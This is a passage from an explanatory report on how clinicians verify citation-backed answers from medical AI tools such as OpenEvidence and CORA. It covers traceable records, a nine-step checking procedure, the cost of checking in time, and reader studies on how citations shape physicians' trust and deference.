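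The share of claims judged to be supported also depends on the standard of proof. *Claim-Level Transparency Analysis of LLM-Generated Diagnostic Reports* examined reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote on hormone and metabolic tests. Its software classed only 2.7% of claims as unsupported, and another 30.2% as biologically reasonable but without a fully verified chain of evidence. Counting both groups as unsupported raises the share to about 33%. The claims were interpretations of laboratory results and carried no citations to the literature, so these figures are not comparable with SourceCheckup's.

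### What a traceable record must keep

A link to an article is a poor record of an answer's evidence because the article may run to 20 pages and the reader has to find the relevant sentence. A tool that stores the exact passage removes this search. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) proposes going further and attaching a verbatim quotation to each claim. Ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words occur in the source by comparing the text. Deciding whether the quotation supports the claim takes judgement, and for this the method uses LLM judges whose verdicts people have validated. Even an accurate quotation can mislead, for instance if it comes from an introduction describing an older belief that the study went on to disprove.

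The record also needs the version of the document. Suppose a guideline recommends one dose in March and a lower one in June. A pharmacist who investigates an overdose in July and follows the link will find the lower dose and conclude that the tool misquoted its source, when the source had changed. Recording the edition and storing the passage prevent this mistake. The date of the search is also needed to show which studies the tool could have found that day.

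Finally, the record must identify the model and its version, because providers replace their models often and the same question with the same passages can produce a different answer after an update. Chanda and colleagues chose a model that a hospital can run itself, partly to keep its version fixed, and they state that services available only over the internet do not allow this. Some providers do offer dated versions, and Vladika and colleagues recorded theirs as the GPT-4o of 20 November 2024. But the provider can withdraw a dated version, after which the hospital cannot repeat the test.

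For CORA, a full record would contain the question, the rewritten queries, the verdicts on sufficiency and all ten passages that reached the answering model, including those it did not cite. If a crucial trial is missing from the ten passages, the search failed, but if the trial is there and the answer contradicts it, the answering model is at fault. Readers cannot tell these two cases apart from the citations in the finished answer, because the trial would be missing from the reference list in both.

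## How a clinician checks an answer against its sources

Jessica Bergsbaken and fellow pharmacy researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found two kinds of error in OpenEvidence that call for different checks. According to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), the tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine and, when asked about managing miscarriage, summarised research that did not apply to the question. Their paper in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* also examines how accurately the tool summarises its own sources, which earlier research had largely overlooked, according to Wisconsin health librarians in WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026). The team tested specific queries about drug treatment, so its examples don't give an error rate for ordinary use.

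A full check of an answer has nine steps. The table lists an error that each can catch and one that it can miss.

| Step | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view before reading | Advice that conflicts with what the clinician knows | A mistake that the clinician shares |
| Decide whether to check | A high-risk answer that would otherwise go straight into use | An error in an answer that looked routine |
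| Confirm that the source exists | An invented reference or a link to the wrong article | A real article that does not support the claim |
| Find the passage | A claim that appears nowhere in the article | A passage that means something else in context |
| Ask whether it establishes the claim | A changed number, or a conclusion stronger than the finding | A mistake in the source itself |
| Judge the study's quality and date | A weak study or an outdated recommendation | Newer evidence that the tool did not cite |
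| Ask whether it applies to this patient | Research on different patients or treatments | A fact about the patient that nobody has recorded |
| Look for what the answer left out | A missing warning, alternative or opposing trial | A gap that the clinician's other sources share |
| Decide and record | A slip between the source and the prescription | An error that survived every earlier step |

### Before reading the answer

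The check starts before the answer appears, when the clinician decides roughly what to expect. For a dose, this can be a range, though a doctor who has never prescribed the drug may not have one in mind. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors in Germany training as general practitioners (GPs). To notice an error, one said, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge".

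Clinicians who form a view before asking can also better judge what it means when the AI agrees, as long as the question doesn't reveal that view. One trainee warned that a suggestive prompt could produce an answer that seems to confirm the doctor's first idea.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a doctor's first view on yes/no questions is right 80% of the time, the tool is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72% of questions and both are wrong on 2%, so when they agree they are right 97% of the time (72 out of 74). Now suppose the doctor includes the first view in the question, and the tool agrees with it 95% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Both are now right on 76% of questions and both are wrong on 10%. They agree more often, but when they agree they are right only 88% of the time (76 out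 of 86).

Clinicians who use OpenEvidence probably often get answers that match their own judgement. The review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* reported that the tool often reinforced clinical decisions rather than altering them. This is reassuring if the decisions were sound, but a doctor who stops checking whenever the answer matches their own view will miss errors that appear in both.

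The clinician then decides whether to check the answer. Raja Abdulnour, an intensive care doctor, told ReachMD that how much he relies on a tool and how sceptical he is of it depend on the stakes of the task, and that he would never surrender his judgement where the patient's life was at risk. Unfamiliarity with the subject is a separate reason to check, because it makes the clinician more likely to miss an error. The dose of a heart medicine deserves a check even if a cardiologist is asking, because a missed error could do serious harm.

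Clinicians can misjudge which answers are risky. A doctor who is new to a drug may not know that its effective dose is close to its dangerous one, and may treat a dosing question as routine. A fixed rule, such as looking up every dose of an unfamiliar drug, makes checking depend less on that judgement.

### From the link to the claim

To confirm that a source exists, the clinician opens the link and compares the title, authors and year with the reference, which takes seconds. The usefulness of this check depends on the tool. Lotan and colleagues did not confirm any invented references in OpenEvidence's answers, so its users will rarely catch anything this way. The German trainees mostly used ChatGPT and the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference work. Twelve of the 17 had personally encountered false or contradictory information from AI, and invented sources were a typical example.

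Finding the passage that supports a claim takes time. A clinician can search the article for the drug's name or for the number in the answer, but a failed search doesn't prove that the claim is missing. The article may use another name for the drug, or give 20 mg four times a day where the answer gives 80 mg a day. Details such as a lower dose for patients with kidney failure may appear only in a table or an appendix. If the full text is behind a paywall, the clinician may see only the abstract, and then has to treat the claim as unchecked.

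Once the clinician has found the passage, it helps to read it and restate its finding without looking at the answer, because reading the answer first makes it easy to see what one expects. The clinician then compares the restatement with the answer, checking the drug, number, unit, frequency and strength of wording. "Patients who took the drug had fewer strokes" is a weaker claim than "the drug prevents strokes", because the patients who took it may have been healthier to begin with.

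For a wrong dose like the one in Wisconsin, the step that catches it depends on where the error arose:

- If the model changed a number that was correct in the source, reading the passage exposes the error.
- If the source gives the high dose for another disease, or for injection rather than tablets, the number matches and the clinician has to read the surrounding text.
- If the source itself is wrong, the answer matches it perfectly. The clinician can then find the error only by consulting something else, such as the drug's official label or the hospital's formulary (its list of approved drugs and doses).

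Doses are therefore easier to check in an independent reference than through the tool's citations, because one lookup can expose an error wherever it arose and is usually quicker than searching a long article. Bergsbaken likewise advises using AI tools "in tandem with other resources". A lookup works best for facts that an official reference lists, and helps less when the clinician has to weigh the studies, for example to decide whether to treat a frail patient at all.

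### From the study to the patient

A passage can support a claim and still be poor evidence for it, so the clinician also looks at the type of study, the number of patients and whether anything has replaced it. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* recommends checking the citation dates, and treats a list with papers from 2011 and nothing from the last two years as a warning sign. Dates can mislead, because a 2011 trial may still be the best evidence on a question that nobody has studied since, and a 2026 review may repeat an old recommendation without examining it. For a guideline, the clinician can check the issuing body's website for a later edition.

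The miscarriage error was one of applicability, meaning the research did not fit the question. Clinicians commonly test the fit with PICO, which divides a clinical question into the patient, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. The clinician writes down these four parts for both the question and the study, then compares them.

In a hypothetical case, a doctor asks an AI tool whether a woman who has miscarried at nine weeks, and has not started bleeding, should take medicine or wait. The tool summarises a trial that compared two doses of the medicine in women at 15 weeks. Every sentence of the summary may be accurate and supported by its citation, but the trial involved women at a different stage of pregnancy and did not include a group who waited. Someone who checks only whether the citations support the sentences would accept this answer.

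Sometimes the mismatch arises because the question is incomplete. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots’ answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that clinicians' questions often lack one or more of the PICO parts. If a doctor asks about "treatment of miscarriage" without giving the stage of pregnancy, the tool may return studies of any stage. Adding the missing detail may prevent the error, and is easier than finding it afterwards.

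Even a study that matches on every PICO element may not cover a patient who has failing kidneys, takes an interacting drug or lives three hours from a hospital. The clinician can compare the study's entry criteria with the patient's record, but both may omit a medicine that the patient buys without a prescription.

### What the answer leaves out

Checking every citation cannot reveal an omission, because an omitted fact has no sentence to trace to a source. An answer can recommend a drug in four accurate sentences and get a perfect score for citation support without mentioning that the drug is dangerous in pregnancy. One of the cited articles may mention pregnancy, but nothing in the answer directs the reader to that page.

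Blasingame and colleagues, information scientists at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, compared the content of chatbots' answers to clinical questions with that of summaries written by a person. They had three chatbots write 45 questions in the PICO format, on treatment, prognosis and causes of disease. An information scientist searched PubMed and wrote an evidence summary for each question. Between January and April 2025, the team put the same questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok, which gave 225 answers. The chatbots reduced every answer and summary to a list of key elements. The information scientists reviewed the lists and worked in pairs to compare each chatbot's answer with the human summary.

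| Result of the comparison | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same key elements in both | 47 | 20.9% |
| Only the information scientist had extra elements | 81 | 36.0% |
| Both had extra elements | 51 | 22.7% |
| Only the chatbot had extra elements | 19 | 8.4% |
| Disagreement on one element | 26 | 11.6% |
| No agreement | 1 | 0.4% |

In 132 of the 225 comparisons (59%), the information scientist's answer had at least one key element that the chatbot's lacked. The reverse was true in 70 (31%). The gaps were usually small, with a median of one extra element on either side. ChatGPT gave linked references in all 45 of its answers, but in 19 of those comparisons only the information scientist's answer had extra elements. A reader could not have found these missing elements by checking whether each cited page supported its sentence.

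These figures are not error rates, because nobody judged whether the extra elements were correct or would have changed a patient's care, and the team did not treat its own summaries as a reference standard. The summaries averaged 1,668 words, compared with 286 to 497 for the chatbots' answers, so some of the gaps reflect shorter answers. Information scientists at the centre have historically needed about eight hours per summary, so a clinician could not produce one between patients. The reviewers also knew which answers came from chatbots, and one reviewer in each pair had written the summary being compared. Chatbots released since then may leave out less.

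The one answer with no agreement shows another kind of omission. Asked whether early signs of damage predict how well stroke patients recover, ChatGPT cited a reference that supported the opposite view from the information scientist's. The other chatbots reported that view as one of several. A doctor who opened ChatGPT's reference would have found support for the answer but would not have learned from it that researchers disagree.

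To find omissions, the clinician needs something to compare the answer with. Before acting on the answer, the clinician can list what any safe recommendation should cover, such as alternatives, interactions, reasons not to treat and follow-up tests. Another option is to skim the headings of a reference article on the same subject. Sensible Medicine suggests watching for unhedged answers on contested topics, since these mean that the search missed the debate. This check works only for readers who already know about the debate.

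A second AI tool may also help, because the chatbots in the Vanderbilt study often included elements that the information scientists did not. But two tools that search the same literature can miss the same paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Deciding and recording

After these steps, the clinician accepts the advice, changes it, rejects it or asks someone else. If the sources conflict and the decision can wait, asking a pharmacist or a specialist may be better than reading more papers. Finding one unsupported sentence is a reason to check any others that affect the decision, although they may be correct.

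A useful note can be short. For the heart medicine, it could give the dose in the AI answer, the dose on the label, the date and the reason for the final choice. Writing the two doses side by side gives the doctor a last chance to notice that they differ. The note also lets a pharmacist who later questions the prescription see what the doctor relied on, even if the tool would now answer differently. But if the doctor misunderstood the label, the note will contain the same mistake.

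### What clinicians say they do and what researchers observed

The German trainees mostly said they checked AI answers against sources they already trusted. Dreher and colleagues interviewed them between March and June 2026, in interviews that averaged 38 minutes. Eight used AI daily and seven several times a week. Twelve said they compared answers with guidelines or standard references, and nine said they relied on their own knowledge. Six said they checked the sources the AI gave, and six said they questioned the AI further. Trainees could mention more than one method, and four of the six who checked the AI's sources also used standard references.

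This affects how much protection citations provide. Citations let clinicians open the AI's own sources, but only about a third of these trainees mentioned doing so. Twice as many consulted a separate reference, which can expose mistakes in the cited source and some omissions. They may have preferred this partly because few of them used OpenEvidence and many had seen chatbots invent sources.

Asking the AI further questions is a less independent check because the same model produces both answers. Some trainees said that AI answers sound certain and that the AI admits an error only when the user contradicts it. A doctor therefore has to suspect an error already to find it this way, and a model that changes its answer when contradicted may also abandon a correct one.

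Nine trainees used AI to test an assessment they had already made. Several said they did so because they worked alone. One explained that in a hospital "you just call the senior physician", whereas in general practice a doctor is more inclined to ask AI. Nine described a risk of false security, where a doctor feels more certain even though the answer may be wrong or incomplete. Three admitted that AI had strongly influenced them or nearly done so.

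The researchers contacted 48 trainees through seminars and interviewed 17, some of whom they already knew. Trainees interested in AI may have been more likely to agree. The interviews are good evidence of the methods that doctors know about, but trainees could report only what they remembered and were willing to say, so their accounts don't show how often doctors use these methods when they're busy.

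Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, observed twelve clinicians thinking aloud as they worked through complex vignettes (written cases rather than real patients) in online sessions of about 90 minutes. Seven of them could use AI tools freely. In this open-ended use, clinicians mostly used the AI to look things up or confirm an idea. They readily gave it a detailed description of the case, but then scanned the output, picked out a single confirming cue and moved on.

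Looking for one detail that confirms what the reader expects is fast and may be enough for a simple fact, but it is a poor way to find errors because the reader stops at the first match. A doctor who expects pneumonia and sees "pneumonia" in the answer may not read the next paragraph, which might explain why the antibiotic is unsafe for this patient. The doctor also has little reason to open a source, and even less to check whether the answer left something out.

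The other five clinicians followed step-by-step instructions for part of the session. They first wrote a note to a specialist about the case, then used the note as their prompt. Rahdari and colleagues report that this group engaged more deeply with the AI. Writing the note may have helped by making the clinicians set out the case before they saw an answer. But the groups were very small and the researchers guided this group more closely, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the note.

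The trainees' accounts and the observed sessions give different impressions of how thoroughly clinicians check. The two studies involved different people, tools and cases, so the difference doesn't mean that the trainees exaggerated. Participants working on vignettes also had no patient to protect, which may have made them less careful than usual, although knowing that a researcher was watching may have made them more careful.

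### The time a check takes

Time limits how many answers a clinician can check. Truveta's *650,000 American physicians. One AI tool* (2026) cites company figures given to NBC News that roughly 650,000 doctors used OpenEvidence for nearly 27 million consultations in April 2026. That is about 41 each, close to the average of 39.5 in the company's logs for June. The table uses assumed check lengths to illustrate how much time checking would take a clinician who asks 40 questions a month and works 20 days.

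| Illustrative plan | Time per month | Time per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes on every answer | 1 hour 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Ten minutes on every answer | 6 hours 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Ten minutes on 10 answers, two on the other 30 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 8 minutes |

In two minutes, a clinician might be able to open one link and look up one dose. In ten, they might be able to read the relevant passage, compare the study's patients with their own patient and skim a second reference for omissions. Neither is enough time to check every citation. Lotan and colleagues found an average of 33 references per answer. At that rate, 40 answers would contain about 1,320 references, and spending two minutes on each would take 44 hours.

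Clinicians also have to weigh the time spent checking against the number of errors found. With the invented starting numbers from the safeguard formula, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the clinician recognises 50 of those unaided. That leaves 950 answers to check, including 50 wrong ones. If a ten-minute check exposes 60% of the errors, checking all 950 takes about 158 hours and finds 30 errors, or one every 5.3 hours. On questions outside the clinician's field, where the clinician recognises only 20 of the 100 errors unaided, the same check finds one every 3.4 hours. Within the clinician's field, a two-minute check that exposes only 20% of the errors finds one every 3.2 hours, but it misses the other 80%.

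More than five hours of checking is justified to find a dangerous dose of a heart medicine, but hard to justify for a misstated minor side effect. Ten-minute checks therefore make the most sense for high-stakes answers on unfamiliar subjects, and quick lookups for routine doses. Clinicians may find even this hard to sustain, because in the example about 31 of every 32 ten-minute checks within their own field find nothing wrong.

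## How citations change what clinicians decide

In the second half of their CORA study, a preprint from August 2026, Chanda and colleagues required every physician to read the cited passages and judge whether each one supported the AI's answer before making a final decision. This largely ruled out a lack of time to open the sources as the explanation for accepting a wrong answer. With CORA's answers and sources in front of them, the physicians corrected many of their own mistakes. But when CORA was wrong and a passage seemed to support it, most physicians who had started with the right answer gave it up.

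### The CORA reader study

The participants were 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Three were still in specialist training, and 33 had at least four years of experience after it. Each answered 16 exam-style questions, giving 736 decisions. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA had rated its evidence sufficient, and left out any with more than five cited passages to limit the reading. The invitation described an evaluation of a decision-support tool and did not mention that some of the tool's answers were wrong.

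Every question went through the same three steps.

1. The physician chose an answer alone.
2. The screen showed CORA's choice and the passages it cited. For each passage, the physician answered the question "Does this cited text contain enough information that supports the LLM's answer?"
3. The physician kept the first answer or changed it, without learning whether CORA was right.

The researchers told physicians to judge support separately from whether they believed CORA's answer, and repeated this instruction above every rating. Software that was not given CORA's chosen option highlighted the sentences relevant to the question. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that a source's reputation could not influence the ratings.

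Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

| First answer | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Right (521 decisions) | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong (215 decisions) | 110 | 105 |

The physicians made nearly five corrections for every right answer they overturned. This is a large benefit, but it doesn't show that they were good at telling right advice from wrong. CORA was right in about 87% of the decisions, according to Chanda and colleagues' counts for cases of disagreement. A physician who copied every answer would therefore have scored higher than the average physician who read the sources and thought about them, but would also have accepted all of CORA's errors, including those the physicians caught. An exam score weights all errors equally, but in a clinic one missed melanoma can matter more than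 many misnamed rashes.

### RAIR and RSR

Chanda and colleagues separated good reliance from bad using two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Both measures count only decisions in which just one of the two, the physician or the AI, was right at first, because these are the cases where reliance can change the result.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often physicians accept a correction:

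RAIR is the share of decisions in which the physician switched to the AI's answer, out of those in which the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right.

Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they resist a wrong suggestion:

RSR = decisions in which the physician kept the right answer / decisions in which the physician was first right and the AI wrong.

A physician who always copies the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never changes an answer has the reverse. A physician with perfect judgement would score 100% on both. The table splits the results by perceived support, meaning whether the physician rated at least one passage as supporting CORA's answer.

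| Measure | No support perceived | Support perceived | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| RSR | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

The overall rates are almost equal, at about 64%. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were selective, since deferring to the AI indiscriminately would have produced a high RAIR and an RSR near zero. However, physicians who saw support for wrong advice abandoned their right answer in 15 of 23 cases, while those who saw no support almost always resisted it.

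The RSR figures cover 17 abandoned right answers (15 with perceived support and two without), but the table of all decisions has 23. The article's main text does not explain the other six, so the RSR may leave out part of the harm.

### What a supportive citation is worth

Perceived support did help predict whether CORA was right. The counts below are approximate, based on the published percentages for the 192 questions that three physicians each rated.

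| Majority view of the citations | CORA right | CORA wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 143 | 11 | 7% |
| None supports the answer | 25 | 13 | 34% |
| All questions | 168 | 24 | 12.5% |

CORA's answers were wrong one time in eight. The error rate was about one in 14 when the citations looked supportive and about one in three when they did not. Ratings of citation support are therefore useful, especially as a warning, but it is unsafe to treat them as proof because 11 of the 24 wrong answers still looked supported. A clinic that discarded every answer without apparent support would lose 25 right answers to stop 13 wrong ones, and the other 11 wrong answers would still reach the physician with citations that seemed to confirm them.

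When physicians disagreed with CORA, they reacted to apparent support for its answer much more strongly than the value of that support as evidence justified. In the disagreements where either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases where physicians saw support (84%) and 50 of the 75 where they saw none (67%), a difference of 17 percentage points. But physicians changed their answer in 108 of those 144 cases (75%) and 19 of those 75 (25%), a difference of 50 points.

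The physicians were also too cautious. Even where they saw no support, CORA was right twice as often as they were, yet they kept their own answer three times out of four and missed 33 corrections as a result. Rejecting advice that has no visible evidence is sensible for a doctor who doesn't know how accurate a tool is, and none of these physicians knew.

These ratios depend on who was answering. The physicians in the study were right on 71% of questions alone, so CORA was right in most disagreements. Suppose instead that a leading specialist and the tool disagree 100 times, the specialist is right in 60 of those cases, and every answer seems to have support. A specialist who switched at the rates in the study would correct about 31 wrong answers but abandon about 39 right ones, so the switching that helped the average participant would leave the specialist with about eight fewer right answers.

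The link between support and correctness may also be weaker in other products. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, and found that their accuracy was unrelated to how well their citations supported them. Overviews without citations scored about as well on physicians' marking schemes as those with them. The sources may have been out of date, the model may have relied on its training, or the system may have looked for citations after writing the answer. The CORA study was more likely to find a connection between citations and correctness because it kept only questions for which CORA had rated the evidence sufficient.

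Citations nonetheless have value in the CORA results. Of the 110 corrections, 93 came when the physician saw support in the cited passages, and a doctor who has made a mistake needs some reason to believe an AI that disagrees. Physicians also resisted wrong advice most often when they found nothing in the passages to support it, keeping their right answer in 23 of 25 such cases. Without citations, they could not have noticed that the evidence was missing.

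### Whether the citations caused the deference

The physicians rated the support themselves, and it was not randomly assigned. Those who saw support deferred more, but seeing it may not have been the reason.

Alternatively, physicians may have made up their minds about CORA's answer before rating the passages, since they saw the answer first. A doctor who immediately agreed with the answer "rosacea" might find support in a passage that a more doubtful colleague would reject, while one who was sure CORA was wrong might judge the same passage harshly. The repeated instruction to judge the passages separately should have reduced this effect but could not remove it.

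Differences in difficulty between questions could produce the same pattern. On a hard question, a physician may guess the right answer, and will give up a guess more easily than an answer they are sure of. A textbook passage can also seem to fit two diagnoses when the question is hard. Physicians would then see support and change their answer in the same cases, even if the citations had no influence. Inter-rater agreement was low to moderate for single citations and higher for whole questions, which suggests that many passages could be read in more than one way.

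The evidence on resistance is also limited to only 48 of the 736 decisions, because CORA was seldom wrong when the physician was right. Only 23 of those involved perceived support, so one different decision would change that group's rate by more than four percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals are 17.2% to 52.6% for the 34.8% rate with perceived support, and 79.2% to 100% for the 92.0% rate without it. The intervals don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling physicians, which accounts for differences between physicians but not fully for differences between questions. Several physicians answered the same questions, so a few misleading passages could account for many of the 15 lost answers.

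The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so some of the 15 physicians might have changed their answer merely because CORA's was different. It also had no group that took a second look at the questions without help or with an ordinary textbook, so part of the rise from 70.8% to 82.6% may come from thinking twice.

Other features of the study make it unlike routine work, and they do not all push the results in the same direction.

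- **Compulsory ratings.** Participants had to consider every source, whereas clinicians in practice often open none. This probably made them more careful than usual. But someone who has just clicked "Supports" may also find it harder to reject the answer a moment later.
- **Hidden source names.** A famous guideline's name might have made wrong advice more convincing. An old edition's title might have given it away.
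- **Highlighted sentences.** Highlighting made relevant text easy to find, and also drew attention to text on the right subject that proved nothing.
- **Multiple-choice answers.** The right option was always on the screen. A doctor with a real patient may never think of it.

The ratings set *c*, the safeguard formula's term for the chance that the clinician checks the sources, close to 1. Yet even physicians who already knew the right answer saw support for CORA's wrong answer in 23 of 48 cases. If this result holds more widely, getting clinicians to open sources more often will catch fewer errors than hospitals might expect, because clinicians will often conclude that the sources support a wrong answer.

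### An experiment that could settle it

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the correctness of an AI answer and the quality of its citations separately. A researcher would write a right and a wrong answer to each question, then randomly attach different cited passages to them. The table sets out what each combination would show.

| Passages shown | With a right answer | With a wrong answer |
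|---|---|---|
| None | How many doctors switch because of the answer alone | How many doctors resist the answer alone |
| On the same subject, without establishing the answer | Whether the mere presence of a source increases correction | Whether the mere presence of a source weakens resistance |
| Contradicting the answer | Whether contradiction makes doctors reject good advice | Whether doctors notice the contradiction |
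| Stating the answer directly | How much real evidence adds | How doctors respond to an outdated or mistaken source |

The most important comparison concerns wrong answers. Suppose that 80% of physicians keep their right answer when the wrong advice has no citation, and 60% do when it comes with a passage on the same subject. Because physicians were randomly assigned to see the passage or not, the researchers could attribute the 20-point difference to the passage. If the two figures were equal, the gap in the CORA results would need another explanation, such as physicians rating passages to match a decision they had already made.

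Such an experiment would not need to be enormous. A standard formula gives the number of decisions needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% threshold:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For 80% and 60%, *n* is about 79 per group. The CORA study produced only 48 decisions in which the physician started out right and the AI was wrong, because its errors occurred naturally. If half of the AI answers were wrong by design, and physicians again started out right 71% of the time, 736 decisions would yield about 261 such decisions. Divided among the four groups in the table, including the one with no passage, that makes about 65 per group. Reaching 79 in each group would take about 890 decisions. The number actually needed would be higher because decisions by the same physician, or on the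 same question, tend to be similar.

Physicians who notice that a tool is wrong half the time will stop trusting it, so the researcher could make only a quarter of the answers wrong and recruit twice as many physicians. The researcher could also require half of the participants to rate the sources and let the other half open them only if they wished, which would show how much of the result depends on making people look at the sources. Trials with planted errors have tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice, but have not varied the citations attached to it.

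### Experiments with members of the public

The strongest evidence in favour of citations comes from a similar experiment on people without medical training. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 adults in the United States difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included three clickable sources.

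| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. When the answer also had an explanation, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six points instead of ten. AI answer tools nearly always give explanations, so the smaller figure is more relevant.

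This result seems to contradict the CORA study, but the two studies used different kinds of sources. Kim and colleagues took their sources from an AI search engine and found that they were real, relevant and generally accurate. Participants who opened a source could find that it contradicted Theta, and 45 people wrote that they had gone against the AI when this happened. CORA's citations were the passages that the model listed as the basis for its answer. If a model gives a wrong answer because it misread a passage, the passage is likely to contain something that could lead a clinician to misread it in the same way.

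The benefit for the public also had limits. Participants opened a source for only 22% to 28% of the answers that included sources. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised participants' confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although most of those final answers were wrong. The researchers took the questions from children's books of odd facts and chose ones that fewer than half of a test group could answer. Physicians have more knowledge to draw on, and medical papers are harder to read than a page about Brazil's population.

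Citations can also raise trust when they have nothing to do with the answer. In Ding, Facciani and colleagues' *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), 303 people recruited online each asked a website ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote answers of up to three sentences, which the site displayed with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links that a web search had found for the answer, while others saw links chosen at random from those for earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

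Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). The researchers counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address. Random citations no longer raised trust when people checked them. Average trust in those answers was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not statistically significant.

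This last comparison isn't randomised, and people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it. The participants were also not clinicians, and they rated their trust without having to make a decision. A cardiologist would probably notice an irrelevant link under an answer on beta-blockers. The experiment is most relevant to citations that nobody opens, because readers trust an answer more when it has references, even before they know what the references contain.

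### Trust and good judgement

Several studies have treated clinicians' trust as a sign that source links work. In *Enhancing clinicians’ trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, Carl, Hetz and colleagues (2026) tested UroBot, a chatbot that answers questions on urological cancers. Its answers include references and a preview of the source text. In the trial, 30 urologists compared UroBot with ChatGPT on ten cases. Some of the same researchers at the German Cancer Research Center later worked on CORA.

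| Urologists' assessment | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | 73% | 50% |
| Sources properly attributed | 74% | 30% |
| Sources verifiable | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also preferred UroBot for trust. They had good reasons, since 28% of ChatGPT's citations did not exist or were out of date, and 83% did not point to a specific section. UroBot's citations led to the right guideline subsection and page every time, which saves a doctor much of the work of finding a passage. But UroBot's recommendations were also correct more often, so the trial can't show how much of the trust came from the citations and how much from better advice. More than a quarter of UroBot's recommendations were not correct, and the trial does not show whether its source previews helped urologists spot them.

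A much larger trial tested atomic fact-checking, which splits an answer into small claims and links each one to a guideline. In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) randomised 356 clinicians, who gave 7,476 trust ratings to AI recommendations on cancer treatment. The share expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The average rating rose by almost one standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.94), compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of making the AI transparent.

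Whether the rise in trust is good for patients depends on which recommendations clinicians came to trust. In a hypothetical set of 100 recommendations, 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Clinicians at first trust 27, including three wrong ones, and after a design change they trust 40 more. Those 40 could all be right, or they could include some or all of the other seven wrong ones.

| Where the additional trust goes (invented) | Right and trusted | Wrong and trusted |
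|---|---|---|
| Only to right recommendations | 64 | 3 |
| To right and wrong ones in proportion | 60 | 7 |
| To every wrong one, and the rest to right ones | 57 | 10 |

Each row has the same total, so all of them produce the same trust score. In the best case, clinicians accept 40 more correct recommendations and no more wrong ones. In the worst, they accept 33 more correct recommendations and every wrong one. Raising trust is a reasonable aim if clinicians are ignoring a tool that is usually right, as the CORA physicians did when they rejected 33 of the 50 correct suggestions for which they saw no support. But a developer has to show that trust in wrong recommendations stays low.

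Physicians' general impressions of an answer don't seem to reflect the quality of its references. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found no correlation between expert physicians' satisfaction with AI answers to complex medical dilemmas and objective measures of the citations. The study concludes that hospitals should not rely on physicians as gatekeepers for information from these tools. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a doctor can be satisfied with a clear and useful answer without having tried to check its references, and might do better when asked to judge them directly. The CORA physicians were asked to do so, and their judgements helped separate right answers from wrong ones, though they missed nearly half of the errors.

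Chanda and colleagues recommend that evaluations report separately on cases where the clinician and the tool disagree, especially those where the tool is wrong. Few studies can currently do this. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of LLMs in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure.

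## Whether clinicians reject wrong advice in experiments

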